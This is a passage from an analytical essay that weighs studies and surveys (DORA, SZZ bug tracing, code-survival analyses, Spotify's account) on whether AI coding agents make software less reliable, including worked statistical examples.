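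*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged PRs by agents with 2,275 by humans, all from popular Python projects. The researchers traced bug fixes back to the commits that introduced the bugs. To make the groups comparable, they divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts and drew equal numbers of agent and human PRs from each.

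Agent PRs were less likely to contain a bug-inducing commit in all four parts, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last, where it was still too small to matter much in practice. In an earlier benchmark, the tracing method identified the wrong commit more often than the right one, and random errors of this kind tend to hide real differences.

The agents' rate fell between the second and third parts. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that developers had learned to use the agents better or that the agents had improved. There was also less time for anyone to discover bugs in the later PRs, which would lower the rate by itself. The comparison with human PRs is less affected by this because both groups had about the same amount of time.

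### Easier tasks

Agents could do well in these comparisons simply because people give them easier work. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers mostly used agents for repetitive, well-structured jobs, most commonly documentation, dependency updates and tests. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 84% of the agents' documentation PRs but only 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their performance improvements. Both the choice of tasks and the merge decisions therefore tilt merged agent code towards changes that are unlikely to break anything.

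The effect can be large enough to reverse a comparison, as some invented numbers show.

| | Documentation PRs | Feature PRs | Faulty PRs overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 20% of their PRs, 1% faulty | 80% of their PRs, 10% faulty | 8.2% |
| Agents | 60% of their PRs, 1% faulty | 40% of their PRs, 15% faulty | 6.6% |

In this example, the agents' features are faulty 50% more often than the human ones, but the agents' overall fault rate is lower because they write more documentation.

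The researchers dealt with part of this problem. Kraishan chose human PRs from the same months and from projects that also used agents, and checked whether PR size explained the difference in security weaknesses. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues matched PRs by project and period. But neither study matched agent and human PRs by task. Kraishan says the data cannot show whether the agents did well because they write cautious code or because people give them well-defined assignments.

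The repair study did not match by task either, but its bias should favour the agents. If agents had easier tasks and their code still needed more repairs, the gap on comparable tasks is probably wider than 1.62.

Strict reviewing doesn't seem to explain the differences between agents. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* reports that maintainers merged 82.6% of Codex's PRs and only 53.8% of Devin's. Maintainers reverted Devin's merged changes more than twice as often as Codex's, the opposite of what we would expect if stricter review left better code. Codex may have received easier tasks, or its code may have been better to begin with.

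The company study is less exposed to this problem. He and colleagues accept that the company's AI label may favour safer changes, so they compared labelled and unlabelled PRs by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, and still treated the results as correlations. The revert figures, however, count all of a developer's PRs, whichever tool wrote them. A company can hardly reserve AI for easy work when AI writes about 90% of its PRs, and the added PRs contained proportionally more features and bug fixes than before. Easy tasks are therefore unlikely to explain why reverts per PR did not rise at this company. The greater uncertainty is whether reverts capture enough of the faults.

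### Code that somebody else has to change

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested maintainability, which the company study could not measure, in an experiment that removed differences between tasks by giving everyone the same one. The 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, worked on a small Java web application for finding recipes. In the first phase, about half of them added a feature, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, 75 other participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. If AI-assisted code were harder to understand, the developers who inherited it should have needed more time or produced worse code.

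There was no clear sign of either. The median time was 136 minutes for developers who inherited AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.56). Their finished programs scored 8.49 and 8.44 out of 10, respectively, on CodeHealth, a measure of code quality, and the tests covered about 70% of the code in both groups. CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, Borg's employer, but the times and test coverage do not depend on CodeHealth.

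The problems differed somewhat between the two kinds of code. Developers who extended AI-assisted code made an already complex method worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% in the other group. But they were also more likely to simplify such a method enough that CodeHealth no longer flagged it as complex (20% against 9%), and less likely to introduce some other problems. Both help explain why the overall scores were so close.

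The experiment was too small to settle the question. Borg and colleagues calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase. With only 75, they had a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The 95% interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so inheriting AI-assisted code could still add about a fifth to the time the work takes.

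Participants in the first phase also chose whether to use AI. The AI group had more Java beginners, which should have made its code worse if it had any effect. The researchers discarded solutions that failed the acceptance tests, so only working code went forward, as with merged PRs. They finished collecting data in January 2025 and saw no participant hand the whole first task to an autonomous agent.

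## The view that AI magnifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses

Faros' customers recorded many more incidents as they used more AI, while the company that He and colleagues studied doubled its output without a matching rise in reverts. Some people think that both results are right because the teams differed, and that an AI tool speeds up whatever a team already does, good or bad.

AI could magnify a team's strengths and weaknesses by imitating its existing practices. In the DevOps Paradox podcast episode *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the developer Viktor Farcic argues that an agent reads how a project already does things and produces more of the same. If the existing tests are flaky, meaning they pass or fail at random, the new ones will probably be flaky too.

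### How DORA turns answers into estimates

Most of the evidence for this view comes from DORA, which surveys people in technical roles, from developers to senior executives. The surveys grew out of research that Gene Kim worked on in 2013 with Nicole Forsgren and Jez Humble, and DORA joined Google Cloud in 2018. Google sells AI coding tools and cloud platforms, so it benefits when companies adopt AI and when they follow DORA's advice to invest in platforms.

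DORA combines the answers to related questions into a score. The 2025 score for AI adoption, for example, combines three indicators. A statistical model then estimates how scores for outcomes such as delivery stability differ between respondents who use AI more and those who use it less. When DORA refers to an increase in AI adoption, it means a difference between respondents at one time, not a change observed within a team.

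*Highlights from the 10th DORA report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2024) reported the results that made DORA's work on AI famous. The last two rows below come from DORA's own summary (DORA, 2024).

| Outcome | Estimated change with a 25% increase in AI adoption |
|---|---|
| Delivery stability | −7.2% |
| Delivery throughput | −1.5% |
| Documentation quality | +7.5% |
| Code quality | +3.4% |
| Code review speed | +3.1% |
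| Approval speed | +1.3% |
| Code complexity | −1.8% |

These are percentages of survey scores. A 7.2% fall in stability does not mean 7.2% more failed deployments or 7.2 more failures per hundred, and it can't easily be converted into either. The 25% refers to an increase in how much respondents said they relied on AI, not in the number of developers who had the tools.

DORA's 2024 survey had about 3,000 respondents. Articles about it often give the sample as 39,000, which is roughly how many people had answered DORA's surveys over a decade.

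DORA's charts show 89% credible intervals, which means that if the model is right, the true value has an 89% probability of lying inside the interval. These intervals are about a fifth narrower than the usual 95% ones, so they make the results look slightly more certain. Harvey and DeBellis give only the central estimates, and without an interval it is hard to tell whether a 1.5% fall in throughput differs from no change. The fall in stability is larger, and it is the one that appeared again a year later.

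In the 2024 results, people who used more AI reported better and simpler code, yet less stable releases. They may have been wrong about the code, since 39% of respondents had little or no trust in AI-written code. If they were right, the instability must have arisen somewhere between writing the code and running it.

### The 2025 survey and what followed

DORA ran its next survey from 13 June to 21 July 2025. Among nearly 5,000 respondents, greater AI use was now associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. DORA interprets this as a sign that teams had adapted for speed before their testing and release systems could handle it safely. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that this order was unsurprising because there is always pressure to move faster, and stability comes second.

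The 2025 effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread, so they can't be compared directly with the 2024 percentages. The chart summarising them runs from −0.05 to 0.20. Even with an effect of 0.20, a team whose AI use was one standard deviation above average would move from the 50th percentile of instability to about the 58th, if scores follow a normal distribution. AI use is therefore a fairly weak guide to whether a particular team's releases will fail.

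The change in throughput could reflect better tools, more practice or a different set of respondents. Kim, who co-wrote a book in favour of AI coding, had called the 2024 result an anomaly. He expected it to look different once people learned to use the tools, and he was right about throughput.

DORA has not published an annual report for 2026. In September 2026, Google's download page still offered Google Cloud's *2025 DORA State of AI-assisted Software Development report* (2025), and the conference talk *AI is an Amplifier* (Harvey, 2026) presented the 2025 findings. The newest survey answers therefore date from before agents became common.

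DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (April 2026) is a guide to calculating the return on spending on AI tools. Its central claim, that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, comes from DORA's 2025 research. InfoQ (2026) quotes the guide's warning to treat the calculations as a "high-uncertainty estimate".

The guide predicts that most organisations will go through a "J-curve", in which performance dips after they adopt AI and later rises above its starting point. It gives three reasons for the dip: developers spend time learning the tools, they spend more time checking code they don't trust, and testing and approval have to adjust to more changes. If the guide is right, some of the instability that follows adoption is temporary.

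This is plausible, but the guide also calls the depth and length of the dip unpredictable, which makes the claim hard to test. A company whose releases are still failing after a year could be near the bottom of the curve, or its releases could simply have become less reliable. DORA's two surveys can't distinguish these cases because they did not follow the same teams over time.

*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026), a personal blog post, presents incident figures as findings of the DORA guide. The figures match Faros', but they are not results of DORA's survey, so they don't independently confirm Faros' findings.

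### Larger batches

According to DORA, delivery becomes less stable because AI lets developers write more code, they put more of it into each release, and the controls on releases are too weak for the larger changes. Harvey and DeBellis describe small batches and robust testing as basics that teams still need even when their development process improves.

DORA inferred in 2024 that batches had grown, since developers could produce more code in the same time. Harvey and DeBellis cite no measurement of batch size, but records from other sources have since made the inference more credible. Pull requests grew at the company in He and colleagues' study and became 51% larger among Faros' customers, where teams with deployment records also deployed less often. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that reviews, one of the controls, took longer after firms adopted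 agents. None of these studies counted the changes in each deployment, which would be needed to test DORA's explanation.

That number has a large effect on the change failure rate. Suppose each change has a probability *p* of causing a failure, and changes fail independently of each other. A deployment of *n* changes succeeds only if all of them are sound, so the probability that it fails is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

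With *p* at 2%, a team that ships 100 changes would get these results.

| Changes per deployment | Deployments | Chance that a deployment fails | Expected failed deployments | Expected faulty changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.0% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 9.6% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 18.3% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 20 | 5 | 33.2% | 1.7 | 2 |

Increasing the batch size from 5 changes per deployment to 10 nearly doubles the change failure rate, even though each change is no more likely to be faulty. Users encounter two faults at either size. The number of failed deployments falls slightly, because two faulty changes sometimes go out together and count as one failure.

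The change failure rate can rise even when code improves. If the risk of failure per change fell from 2% to 1.5% while batches grew from 5 changes to 10, the failure rate would still rise from 9.6% to 14.0%. A rise from 9.6% to 18.3% could occur because batches doubled from 5 changes to 10 at a constant 2% risk per change, or because batches stayed at 5 and the risk doubled to almost 4%. Someone who sees only the failure rate cannot tell which happened.

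According to 7ynk3r, DORA's financial model assumes that the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. A small increase in batch size can produce about the same rise. If each change has a 1% chance of failing, shipping six changes at a time instead of five raises the failure rate from 4.9% to 5.9%.

The calculation assumes that faults are independent, and they may not be. An agent that gets the shop's discount rules wrong could repeat the mistake in every change it makes that afternoon. Faults would then cluster in a few deployments, and the failure rate would rise less steeply with batch size. The calculation also assumes that every change is equally risky. If risk is proportional to the number of lines, a PR that is 51% larger has a 3.0% chance of failing instead of 2%, so the failure rate can rise even when the number of PRs per deployment stays the same.

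Large batches still do harm, for reasons that the formula leaves out. When a deployment of ten changes breaks the checkout, the team has ten possible causes to check, and rolling it back usually removes nine good changes along with the bad one. The outage may last longer as a result. A mistake like the double discount, however, breaks nothing visibly when it is released. It would reach users whether it shipped in a batch of one or a batch of twenty, unless a reviewer read the smaller batch more carefully. Batch size can therefore explain much of the instability that DORA reports, but very little about silent defects.

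### What magnifying would look like

Good teams had fewer failures than bad teams before AI. The claim that AI amplifies a team's strengths and weaknesses is stronger, because it requires AI to affect good and bad teams differently. The following change failure rates are invented.

| | Strong team | Weak team | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| After, if AI magnifies strengths and weaknesses | 4% | 18% | 14 points |
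| After, if AI makes every release a fifth riskier | 6% | 18% | 12 points |

AI magnifies a team's strengths only if strong teams become more reliable after adopting it. If they merely deteriorate more slowly than weak teams, good practices are limiting the damage, which is useful to know but much less encouraging. The gap between strong and weak teams widens in both cases, so a wider gap alone doesn't show that AI magnifies strengths.

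Kim's foreword to DORA's 2025 report gives two company examples, both about output. At Adidas, teams that could work independently and get feedback quickly gained 20–30% in productivity, while teams that depended on a central business system gained little or nothing. At Booking.com, developers trained in the tools produced up to 30% more merge requests. Neither example includes a failure rate, so they support the idea that practices affect speed but provide little evidence about reliability.

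### DORA's seven capabilities

According to Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, DORA tests the idea mainly through seven capabilities, and it published a separate guide to them in December 2025. They are a clear and communicated position on AI, healthy internal data, internal data that AI tools can use, strong version control, work in small batches, a focus on users, and a good internal platform (the shared tools that a company's teams use to build, test and release software).

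DORA looked for moderation, where the link between AI use and an outcome is stronger or weaker among teams with a given capability. This is the right kind of test because it separates the benefit of a good practice from its effect on how well AI works. But it also matters which outcomes are moderated. In DORA's corrected chart captions, a clear position on AI moderates AI's effect on throughput and organisational performance, and frequent commits moderate its effect on individual effectiveness.

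Sev (2026), in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, a newsletter summary of the 2025 report, adds that small batches were associated with less friction and better product performance. AI adoption was also associated with better performance where teams focused on users and worse performance where they did not. That reversal is what real amplification would look like, although the outcome is again performance. None of these outcomes is delivery instability. The newsletter has a heading about small batches protecting against instability, but the benefits listed under it are lower friction and better products.

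The results for internal platforms don't fit the simple version of the theory. DORA found that performance rose despite an increase in instability, and suggested that this was "a form of risk compensation". (The first edition mistakenly said "stability" instead of "instability", which reversed the meaning.) If a platform makes a bad release quick and easy to undo, a team can take more risks. There were signs of this in 2024 as well. DORA's summary for that year reports 8% lower throughput among platform users than among other respondents, and DORA warned that platforms could also reduce stability.

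Accepting more failures in return for fast recovery may make sense when failures are obvious. A shop that can undo a broken checkout within two minutes loses few sales. But fast recovery would not have helped with the double discount during the three weeks before the accountant noticed it.

All of these findings are associations. Respondents described their practices, AI use and results in the same survey, so people who think highly of their team may have rated everything highly. Companies with more money may also have better platforms and AI tools. Faros's contrary claim, that disciplined organisations declined just as much, is no easier to check.

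Adopting AI can also change a team's practices, so its "existing strengths" may not stay the same. At the company in He and colleagues' study, for example, people reviewed a smaller share of PRs as AI use grew. LeadDev's *AI coding made us faster. Why did incidents increase?* (2026) takes the amplifier view but also warns about models that test their own code. A team could keep its high test coverage while the tests became worse at finding mistakes. Surveys that measure practices and AI use at the same time would have trouble detecting this.

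### Projects that give AI tools written instructions

Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, used project records instead of opinions. They looked for files that tell AI tools how to work on a project, such as a list of coding rules or a description of the software's design. A rule might require the tool to run a code scanner before it reports a task complete. Teams store these files with the code, so researchers can see which teams have them without asking.

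The study first covered 441 private repositories from 27 companies, and two thirds of the repositories had no instruction files. It then covered open-source projects from an earlier difference-in-differences study of agent adoption. The main analysis is of projects whose first AI tool was an agent. Of these, 214 had no instruction files and 182 had at least one.

| Estimated change after adopting agents | No instruction files | Instruction files |
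|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Static analysis warnings | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Duplicated code (share of lines) | +15.4% | +14.2% |
| Commits per month | +37.6% | +27.5% |
| Lines added per month | +48.1% | +68.7% |

Cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rises with features such as nested conditions. It increased about half as much in projects with instruction files as in projects without them, even though the projects with these files added more lines. An earlier study of projects that adopted the Cursor editor found a 41% increase, which is between the increases in the two groups.

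Both groups got worse on complexity, warnings and duplication, so the result resembles the last row of the invented example more than the row above it. AI did not magnify any strengths of the projects with instruction files into simpler code. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues divided the projects into smaller groups, they found no clear increase in complexity among those with more elaborate files, such as definitions of specialised agents. But these groups contained only 23 and 40 projects, so they could have missed a moderate increase.

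The gap between the two main groups could also be due to chance. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report whether each group's increase is statistically significant, but not whether the difference between them is. Their standard errors allow a rough check. On the logarithmic scale that the study uses, the increases in complexity are 0.423 (standard error 0.118) and 0.236 (standard error 0.077), so the difference is 0.187. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of that difference is

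√(0.118² + 0.077²) = 0.141,

which gives a p-value of about 0.18. The same calculation for warnings gives about 0.40. The groups share comparison projects, so the estimates are not fully independent and the exact values would differ somewhat. Still, a claim that a few pages of instructions halve the damage needs stronger evidence than this.

Timing is a more serious problem for any causal claim, because an instruction file cannot have improved code that an agent wrote before the file existed. The researchers recorded which projects had these files as of November 2025, the end of the study period. Only 3.8% of the projects with files in the main analysis, or about seven, had added one before the month they adopted an agent.

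Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest that some teams added instructions because their code was deteriorating, in which case the study would understate the benefit. The study could also overstate it, since a team that is happy with its agent has more reason to keep using it and write instructions for it. Teams with instruction files may also review code more strictly or use better models. The researchers describe their findings as hypothesis-generating and don't claim that the files caused the difference.

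Even if the files did cause it, the benefit to users would be uncertain. An instruction to run a scanner and fix what it reports will reduce warnings almost by definition. That instruction would not have helped with the double discount, which never triggered a warning. A written rule that each customer may use a code only once might have helped, but the study recorded only whether files existed and did not assess the quality of their contents. Nearly three quarters of the files in the company repositories had never changed since they were added.

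### Spotify's controls

If AI magnifies a team's strengths, Spotify should be among the companies that benefit, because it had strong delivery practices before it had agents. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* describes a system for updating hundreds or thousands of software components at once, which the company built when its code was growing seven times faster than its engineering staff. The system has merged more than 2.5 million maintenance PRs, most of them with no person involved.

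AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of changes that Spotify merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* (September 2026), Tyson Singer, the company's head of technology, says that the pace of change was one of the main problems and that poor AI code was not. He names four areas that came under strain.

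| Area | What went wrong | What Spotify changed |
|---|---|---|
| Processing new uploads | Podcast episodes that usually appeared within minutes took hours, and some failures alerted nobody | Monitoring of the whole process, more capacity, lower priority for background jobs |
| Automated updates | An upgrade to a software dependency passed the checks and then failed in production | Stronger safeguards, more capacity for rollbacks, updates during the owning team's working hours |
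| Computing capacity | Traffic moved to another region after a failure, and there was too little spare capacity there | More reserved capacity, lower priority for less important services |
| Mobile app | Releases looked healthy one by one while small faults accumulated | Singer says quality measurement has to keep pace with faster releases |

The failed upgrade is an escaped defect, and it happened at a company with years of experience automating such changes. But Singer does not say that AI wrote the upgrade, and Spotify was automating such updates before it used agents. Either way, the case shows that good checks can miss a fault in an automated change.

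The other areas are only loosely connected to AI-written code. Singer attributes the upload delays to ordinary causes, including a scheduling bug that cut processing capacity by about 10%. The shortage of computing power is an indirect effect of AI, because industry-wide demand has used up capacity that Spotify could once count on. A count of Spotify's incidents would have included these failures, and a before-and-after study could easily have attributed them to the company's AI coding tools.

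Spotify's mobile app fits the amplifier view best. The company has long alternated between shipping features quickly and repairing the quality problems that follow, and Singer says AI has sped up this cycle. A fault that affects only certain phones may be too rare to stop any single release, so such faults can accumulate across releases, and faster development gives the company less time to notice. AI appears to have magnified a weakness in a company that was strong in many other respects, which suggests that classing whole teams as strong or weak is rather crude.

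Singer's account is also Spotify's defence of its own record. In *Quitting Spotify Podcasts over reliability*, an issue of the *Pragmatic Engineer* newsletter, Gergely explains that he stopped publishing video podcasts on Spotify because he thought reliability had become a low priority across much of the company. Spotify acknowledged in July that podcast creators had experienced two months of reliability problems. In October, three weeks after his article on quality, Singer announced a range of Spotify's internal technology for other companies. His article describes what Spotify did about the problems, but it gives no failure rates from before or after the new controls, so it does not show how well they worked.

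## Whether the measures track defects

Singer could list Spotify's failures because the company records its incidents. Researchers who study open-source projects rarely have such records, so they look for signs of defects in the version history, such as a bug fix, a rewritten line or a second PR that repairs the first. They have to decide what to count in each case, and some of the disagreement about AI code comes from those decisions.

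### Tracing a bug to its source

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agent PRs were no more likely than human ones to introduce bugs. They traced the bugs with SZZ, a four-step method named after its inventors' initials.

1. Find a commit that fixed a bug, usually from a link to a bug report or a word such as "fix" in its message.
2. List the lines that the fix changed or deleted.
3. Look up which earlier commit last changed each of those lines.
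4. Label that earlier commit as the one that introduced the bug.

Researchers then count how many of the labelled commits came from agents and how many from people.

The third step goes wrong if somebody reformatted the file after the bug appeared, because the reformatting was the last change to the line. Tidying nearby code while fixing a bug also causes errors, because SZZ traces the tidied lines too. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a test on the Linux kernel, describes fixes that only add lines, which leave SZZ no old line to trace. The most likely fix for the double discount would also only add a few lines, to check whether the customer has already used the discount code.

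*Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) tested SZZ on 79 Java bugs for which the developer who fixed the bug had named the commit that caused it. The bugs came from *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021). Basic SZZ flagged 186 commits, of which 52 (28%) were true causes, and it missed about a third of the true causes. The most precise of five refined versions was right about 54% of the commits it flagged, but it found fewer than half of the true causes.

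Errors on this scale can hide a large difference. Suppose SZZ correctly traces 28 bugs to human PRs and 42 to the same number of agent PRs, so the agents' code is 50% buggier. If SZZ also wrongly traces 72 bugs to each group, the totals are 100 and 114, and the agents' code looks only 14% buggier. A finding of "no clear difference" from SZZ is therefore weak evidence that the code is equally good.

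Kondo and colleagues also gave the coding agent Claude Code each repository and let it choose how to search. It mostly read the commit history instead of tracing lines, and about 77% of the commits it identified as the source of a bug were correct. Its answers differed from the developers' in 22 cases, and in seven of these the developers had named the wrong commit. In four others, an earlier commit contained a dormant mistake and a later one triggered it. Comparisons between AI and human code depend on how researchers treat such cases. If a person wrote a fragile function years ago and an agent's new feature causes it to fail, the bug could be attributed to either.

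Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, used a coarser version that attributes each bug to the previous commit to the same file. Claude Code's commits came just before a human bug fix a third as often as their share of all commits would predict. But the researchers counted only fixes by people. Agents repair much of their own code, so the count would have missed many of their bugs.

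### How long code lasts

Survival analysis does not require researchers to identify bugs. They follow each line of code from the day it is merged until a later commit changes or deletes it. The method also accounts for lines that are still untouched when the study ends, since researchers know only that these lasted at least that long.

These studies usually report the result as a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly two groups of lines change. Suppose that in one week developers change 10 of every 1,000 human-written lines that were still unchanged when the week began. A hazard ratio of 1.5 for agent code means they change 15 of every 1,000 such agent-written lines that week, and a ratio of 0.8 means they change 8. The published ratio is an average over the whole study. If its 95% interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

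Code survival, like GitClear's churn, counts changes to sound code. Faulty code can also survive, because developers leave it alone until they notice the fault, and code in an abandoned project survives longest because nobody changes it. The lines that caused the double discount would have counted as durable for three weeks.

### One set of code, 88 analyses

*Will It Survive?* (2026) found that agent-written lines lasted longer than human ones when each PR had equal weight, with a hazard ratio of 0.83. Weighting each line equally gave a ratio of 0.91, with an interval that included 1. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reanalyzed the same data to see how much such choices matter. The data are 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged PRs added to 215 repositories, all before August 2025.

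They ran 88 "specifications", each a different combination of choices about how to follow a line of code, which files to include, what to count and whether to compare code across all repositories or only within the same one. Half compared human code with code from agents that developers supervise (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code), and half compared it with code from Devin, to which developers hand whole tasks.

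Code from the supervised agents lasted longer than human code in 42 of 44 specifications (hazard ratio below 1). The difference was statistically significant in 24 of them, and only one specification gave a significant result in the opposite direction. Most of the effect came from Copilot. Within the same repositories, its lines were about a third less likely than human lines to change at any given time, while the intervals for the other three agents' hazard ratios all included 1.

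Devin's result changed direction depending on what counted as one unit.

| Each of these counts once | Devin's hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.90 | 0.43–1.89 |
| PR | 1.19 | 0.91–1.55 |
| Block of neighbouring added lines | 1.56 | 1.07–2.28 |

A single PR accounts for most of this. It added 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme, about 42% of all the Devin lines in the data, and developers later changed fewer than 5% of the PR's lines. Without that PR, the first figure in the table rises from 0.90 to 1.42.

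File selection had an even larger effect. Some projects store tool-generated files or copies of other people's code, and replace them wholesale. When Rahman and colleagues included such files, human lines appeared to change more than twice as often as agent lines, mainly because of one bundled file in a human PR.

### Why the lines in one project are not independent

Lines of code in the same project often change together, so hundreds of thousands of lines provide less evidence than the same number of independent observations. A statistical test that treats each line as independent can therefore make a result look more certain than it is.

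Suppose a researcher follows 1,000 lines in each of five projects that use Devin and five that don't. In some projects a developer runs a formatting tool that rewrites every line at once, and in the rest no lines change. If the tool runs in three of the Devin projects and two of the others, 60% of Devin's lines and 40% of the human-written lines change. This is almost no evidence of a difference, because it compares three projects out of five with two out of five. Clustering by repository means calculating the uncertainty from the ten projects, which puts the gap at about 0.6 standard errors. A test that treats the data as 10,000 independent lines puts it at about 20.

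In the real data, treating Devin's lines of code as independent made the intervals about 50 times too narrow. The table shows the 22 Devin specifications that compared code across repositories.

| How the analysis treats the lines | Devin's code changed sooner | No clear difference | Devin's code lasted longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As independent | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Clustered by PR | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| Clustered by repository | 3 | 18 | 1 |

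When Rahman and colleagues shuffled the labels at random, three or more "sooner" results were common, so the last row isn't good evidence that Devin's code is replaced faster. It also doesn't show that Devin's code lasts as long as human code, because only 31 repositories contained both, and comparisons within them could reliably detect only a roughly threefold difference.

### Similar turnover, more corrections

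Line survival should track defects more closely when we know why each line changed. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed lines in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and sorted later changes to them by purpose. It compared code within projects and clustered by repository.

| Reason for the change | Hazard ratio for agent code | 95% interval |
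|---|---|---|
| Any | 1.11 | 0.85–1.45 |
| Any correction | 1.49 | 1.05–2.12 |
| Bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06–2.16 |
| Revert | 1.42 | 0.57–3.54 |

Developers and agents replaced agent code about as often as human code, but they replaced agent code more often to correct something. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. The interval for reverts is so wide that a study of reverts alone could have missed a large difference in either direction.

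Projects also differed greatly. The replacement rate of agent code relative to human code was about 6% higher for every additional ten percentage points of PRs that a project merged without review. This fits the view that delivery practices matter, but the replacement rate covers changes of every kind, not just bug fixes, and the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller tested explained only 6% of the variation.

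The finding about corrections depends on how changes are classified as corrections. Xia and Miller used rules based on file types, prefixes and keywords, and a language model for unclear cases. Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data. Agent code needed fewer corrections than human code when the labels relied mainly on keywords (a hazard ratio of 0.68), but more when language models assigned the labels (1.37). Neither result was statistically significant, but changing the classifier reversed the direction.

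One commit in their data shows how keywords mislead. Its message begins with "fix:" and describes a code style change made to get a failing automated check to pass. The commit altered 128 lines that Devin had written, mostly without changing the code's structure. The keyword rules counted it as a correction, while two of three language models classed it as an improvement to working code.

Rahman and colleagues tested the classifiers against 618 commits that a person had labelled, using a score where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their keyword rules scored 0.38. The language models scored about 0.7, which is roughly the level of agreement between two people labelling the same commits. Xia and Miller's classifier scored 0.94 on a sample of 100, so it was probably much better than those keyword rules. Their result of 1.49 is also fairly close to the 1.37 that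 Rahman and colleagues got with language models.

But after correcting for the language models' mistakes, Rahman and colleagues found that about 24% of the commits that changed agent code fixed defects, almost exactly the same share as for human code. The two findings may be compatible, because Xia and Miller counted lines, while Rahman and colleagues counted commits. Agents made nearly half of the bug-fix changes to agent-written lines in Xia and Miller's data, and *Agent or Human?* (2026) reports that commits by Claude Code and Copilot change more lines per file than human commits do. If an agent rewrites 40 lines to fix a bug that a person would have fixed by changing five, that bug counts eight times as much when measured by lines. Some of the 49% could therefore come from larger repairs.

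### Repairs that somebody checked

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues avoided this problem by counting PRs that needed a repair. In their September 2026 study, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agent PRs. Counting every later fix to the same files would have overstated repairs. Within 30 days, 22.9% of merged agent PRs had a later PR that was labelled as a fix and edited one of the same files, but only 4.5% had one that repaired the original change. The other apparent repairs fixed something else in the same file.

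The false matches inflated the number of repairs about fivefold and also made the difference between agents' code and human code look smaller. With unchecked fixes, the agents' odds were 1.41 times the human odds.

To check the fixes, two of the researchers labelled 50 pairs of PRs and agreed on 45. They used those 45 to develop instructions for a language model, which judged more than 4,700 other pairs. In later samples of 30 repairs it identified for agent PRs and 30 for human PRs, 27 in each group were real, so it did not seem to favour either group. The method still misses repairs made in other files, after 30 days, or inside PRs with some other label. It would catch the fix for the double discount only if the repair was merged within about a week of the accountant's discovery.

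Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the original agent opened about 70% of the repairs to agent code, while Rahman and colleagues found that people made 88% of the commits that changed agent code. The second figure covers all changes, including new features and tidying, so both findings could be true if agents usually correct their own mistakes and people do most of the other work.

### Code with missing or wrong labels

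All of these comparisons require knowing which code an AI wrote. Some agents add themselves to a commit as a co-author, and a few appear as its author. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) explains that others commit on the developer's behalf and leave no sign that an AI was involved. Autocomplete and code pasted from a chat window usually leave none either, so researchers count this code as human-written.

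Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits with signs of Claude Code, but searching only for its own account would have found 3.3% of them. How much of each agent's work a study finds also depends on whether it searches commits or PRs. The AIDev collection lists 814,522 PRs by Codex and only 5,137 by Claude Code, but Codex left just 843 identifiable commits. Xia and Miller identified agents from commits, so they probably counted most of the Codex work in their projects as human. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues identified agents from PRs, and Codex was their largest group.

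Unlabelled AI code in the human group tends to shrink any real difference between the groups. Suppose 2% of human-written PRs and 3% of agent PRs need a repair, a ratio of 1.5. If 30% of the PRs counted as human contain AI code and need repairs at the agents' rate, the measured human rate rises to 2.3% and the ratio falls to 1.3. Unlabelled AI code could instead widen the measured difference if developers check it unusually well.

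The share of supposedly human PRs that were written with AI is unknown. *AgenTag* (2026) found explicit signs of AI authorship in at least 5% of those it examined, and Rahman and colleagues estimated 5.5% in their sample. Mislabeling on that scale would barely matter, but both figures cover only visible signs. Since most developers now use AI at work, the real share is probably much higher. The opposite error also occurs. A check of 325 supposed agent PRs found that people had written the substance of about 6%.

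### From cheap measures to harm

The measures in this table run roughly from the closest to users' experience to the most remote.

| Measure | What researchers need | Main gap between the measure and harm to users |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents traced to a particular change | A company's private records and people to investigate | Faults that nobody has noticed are missing |
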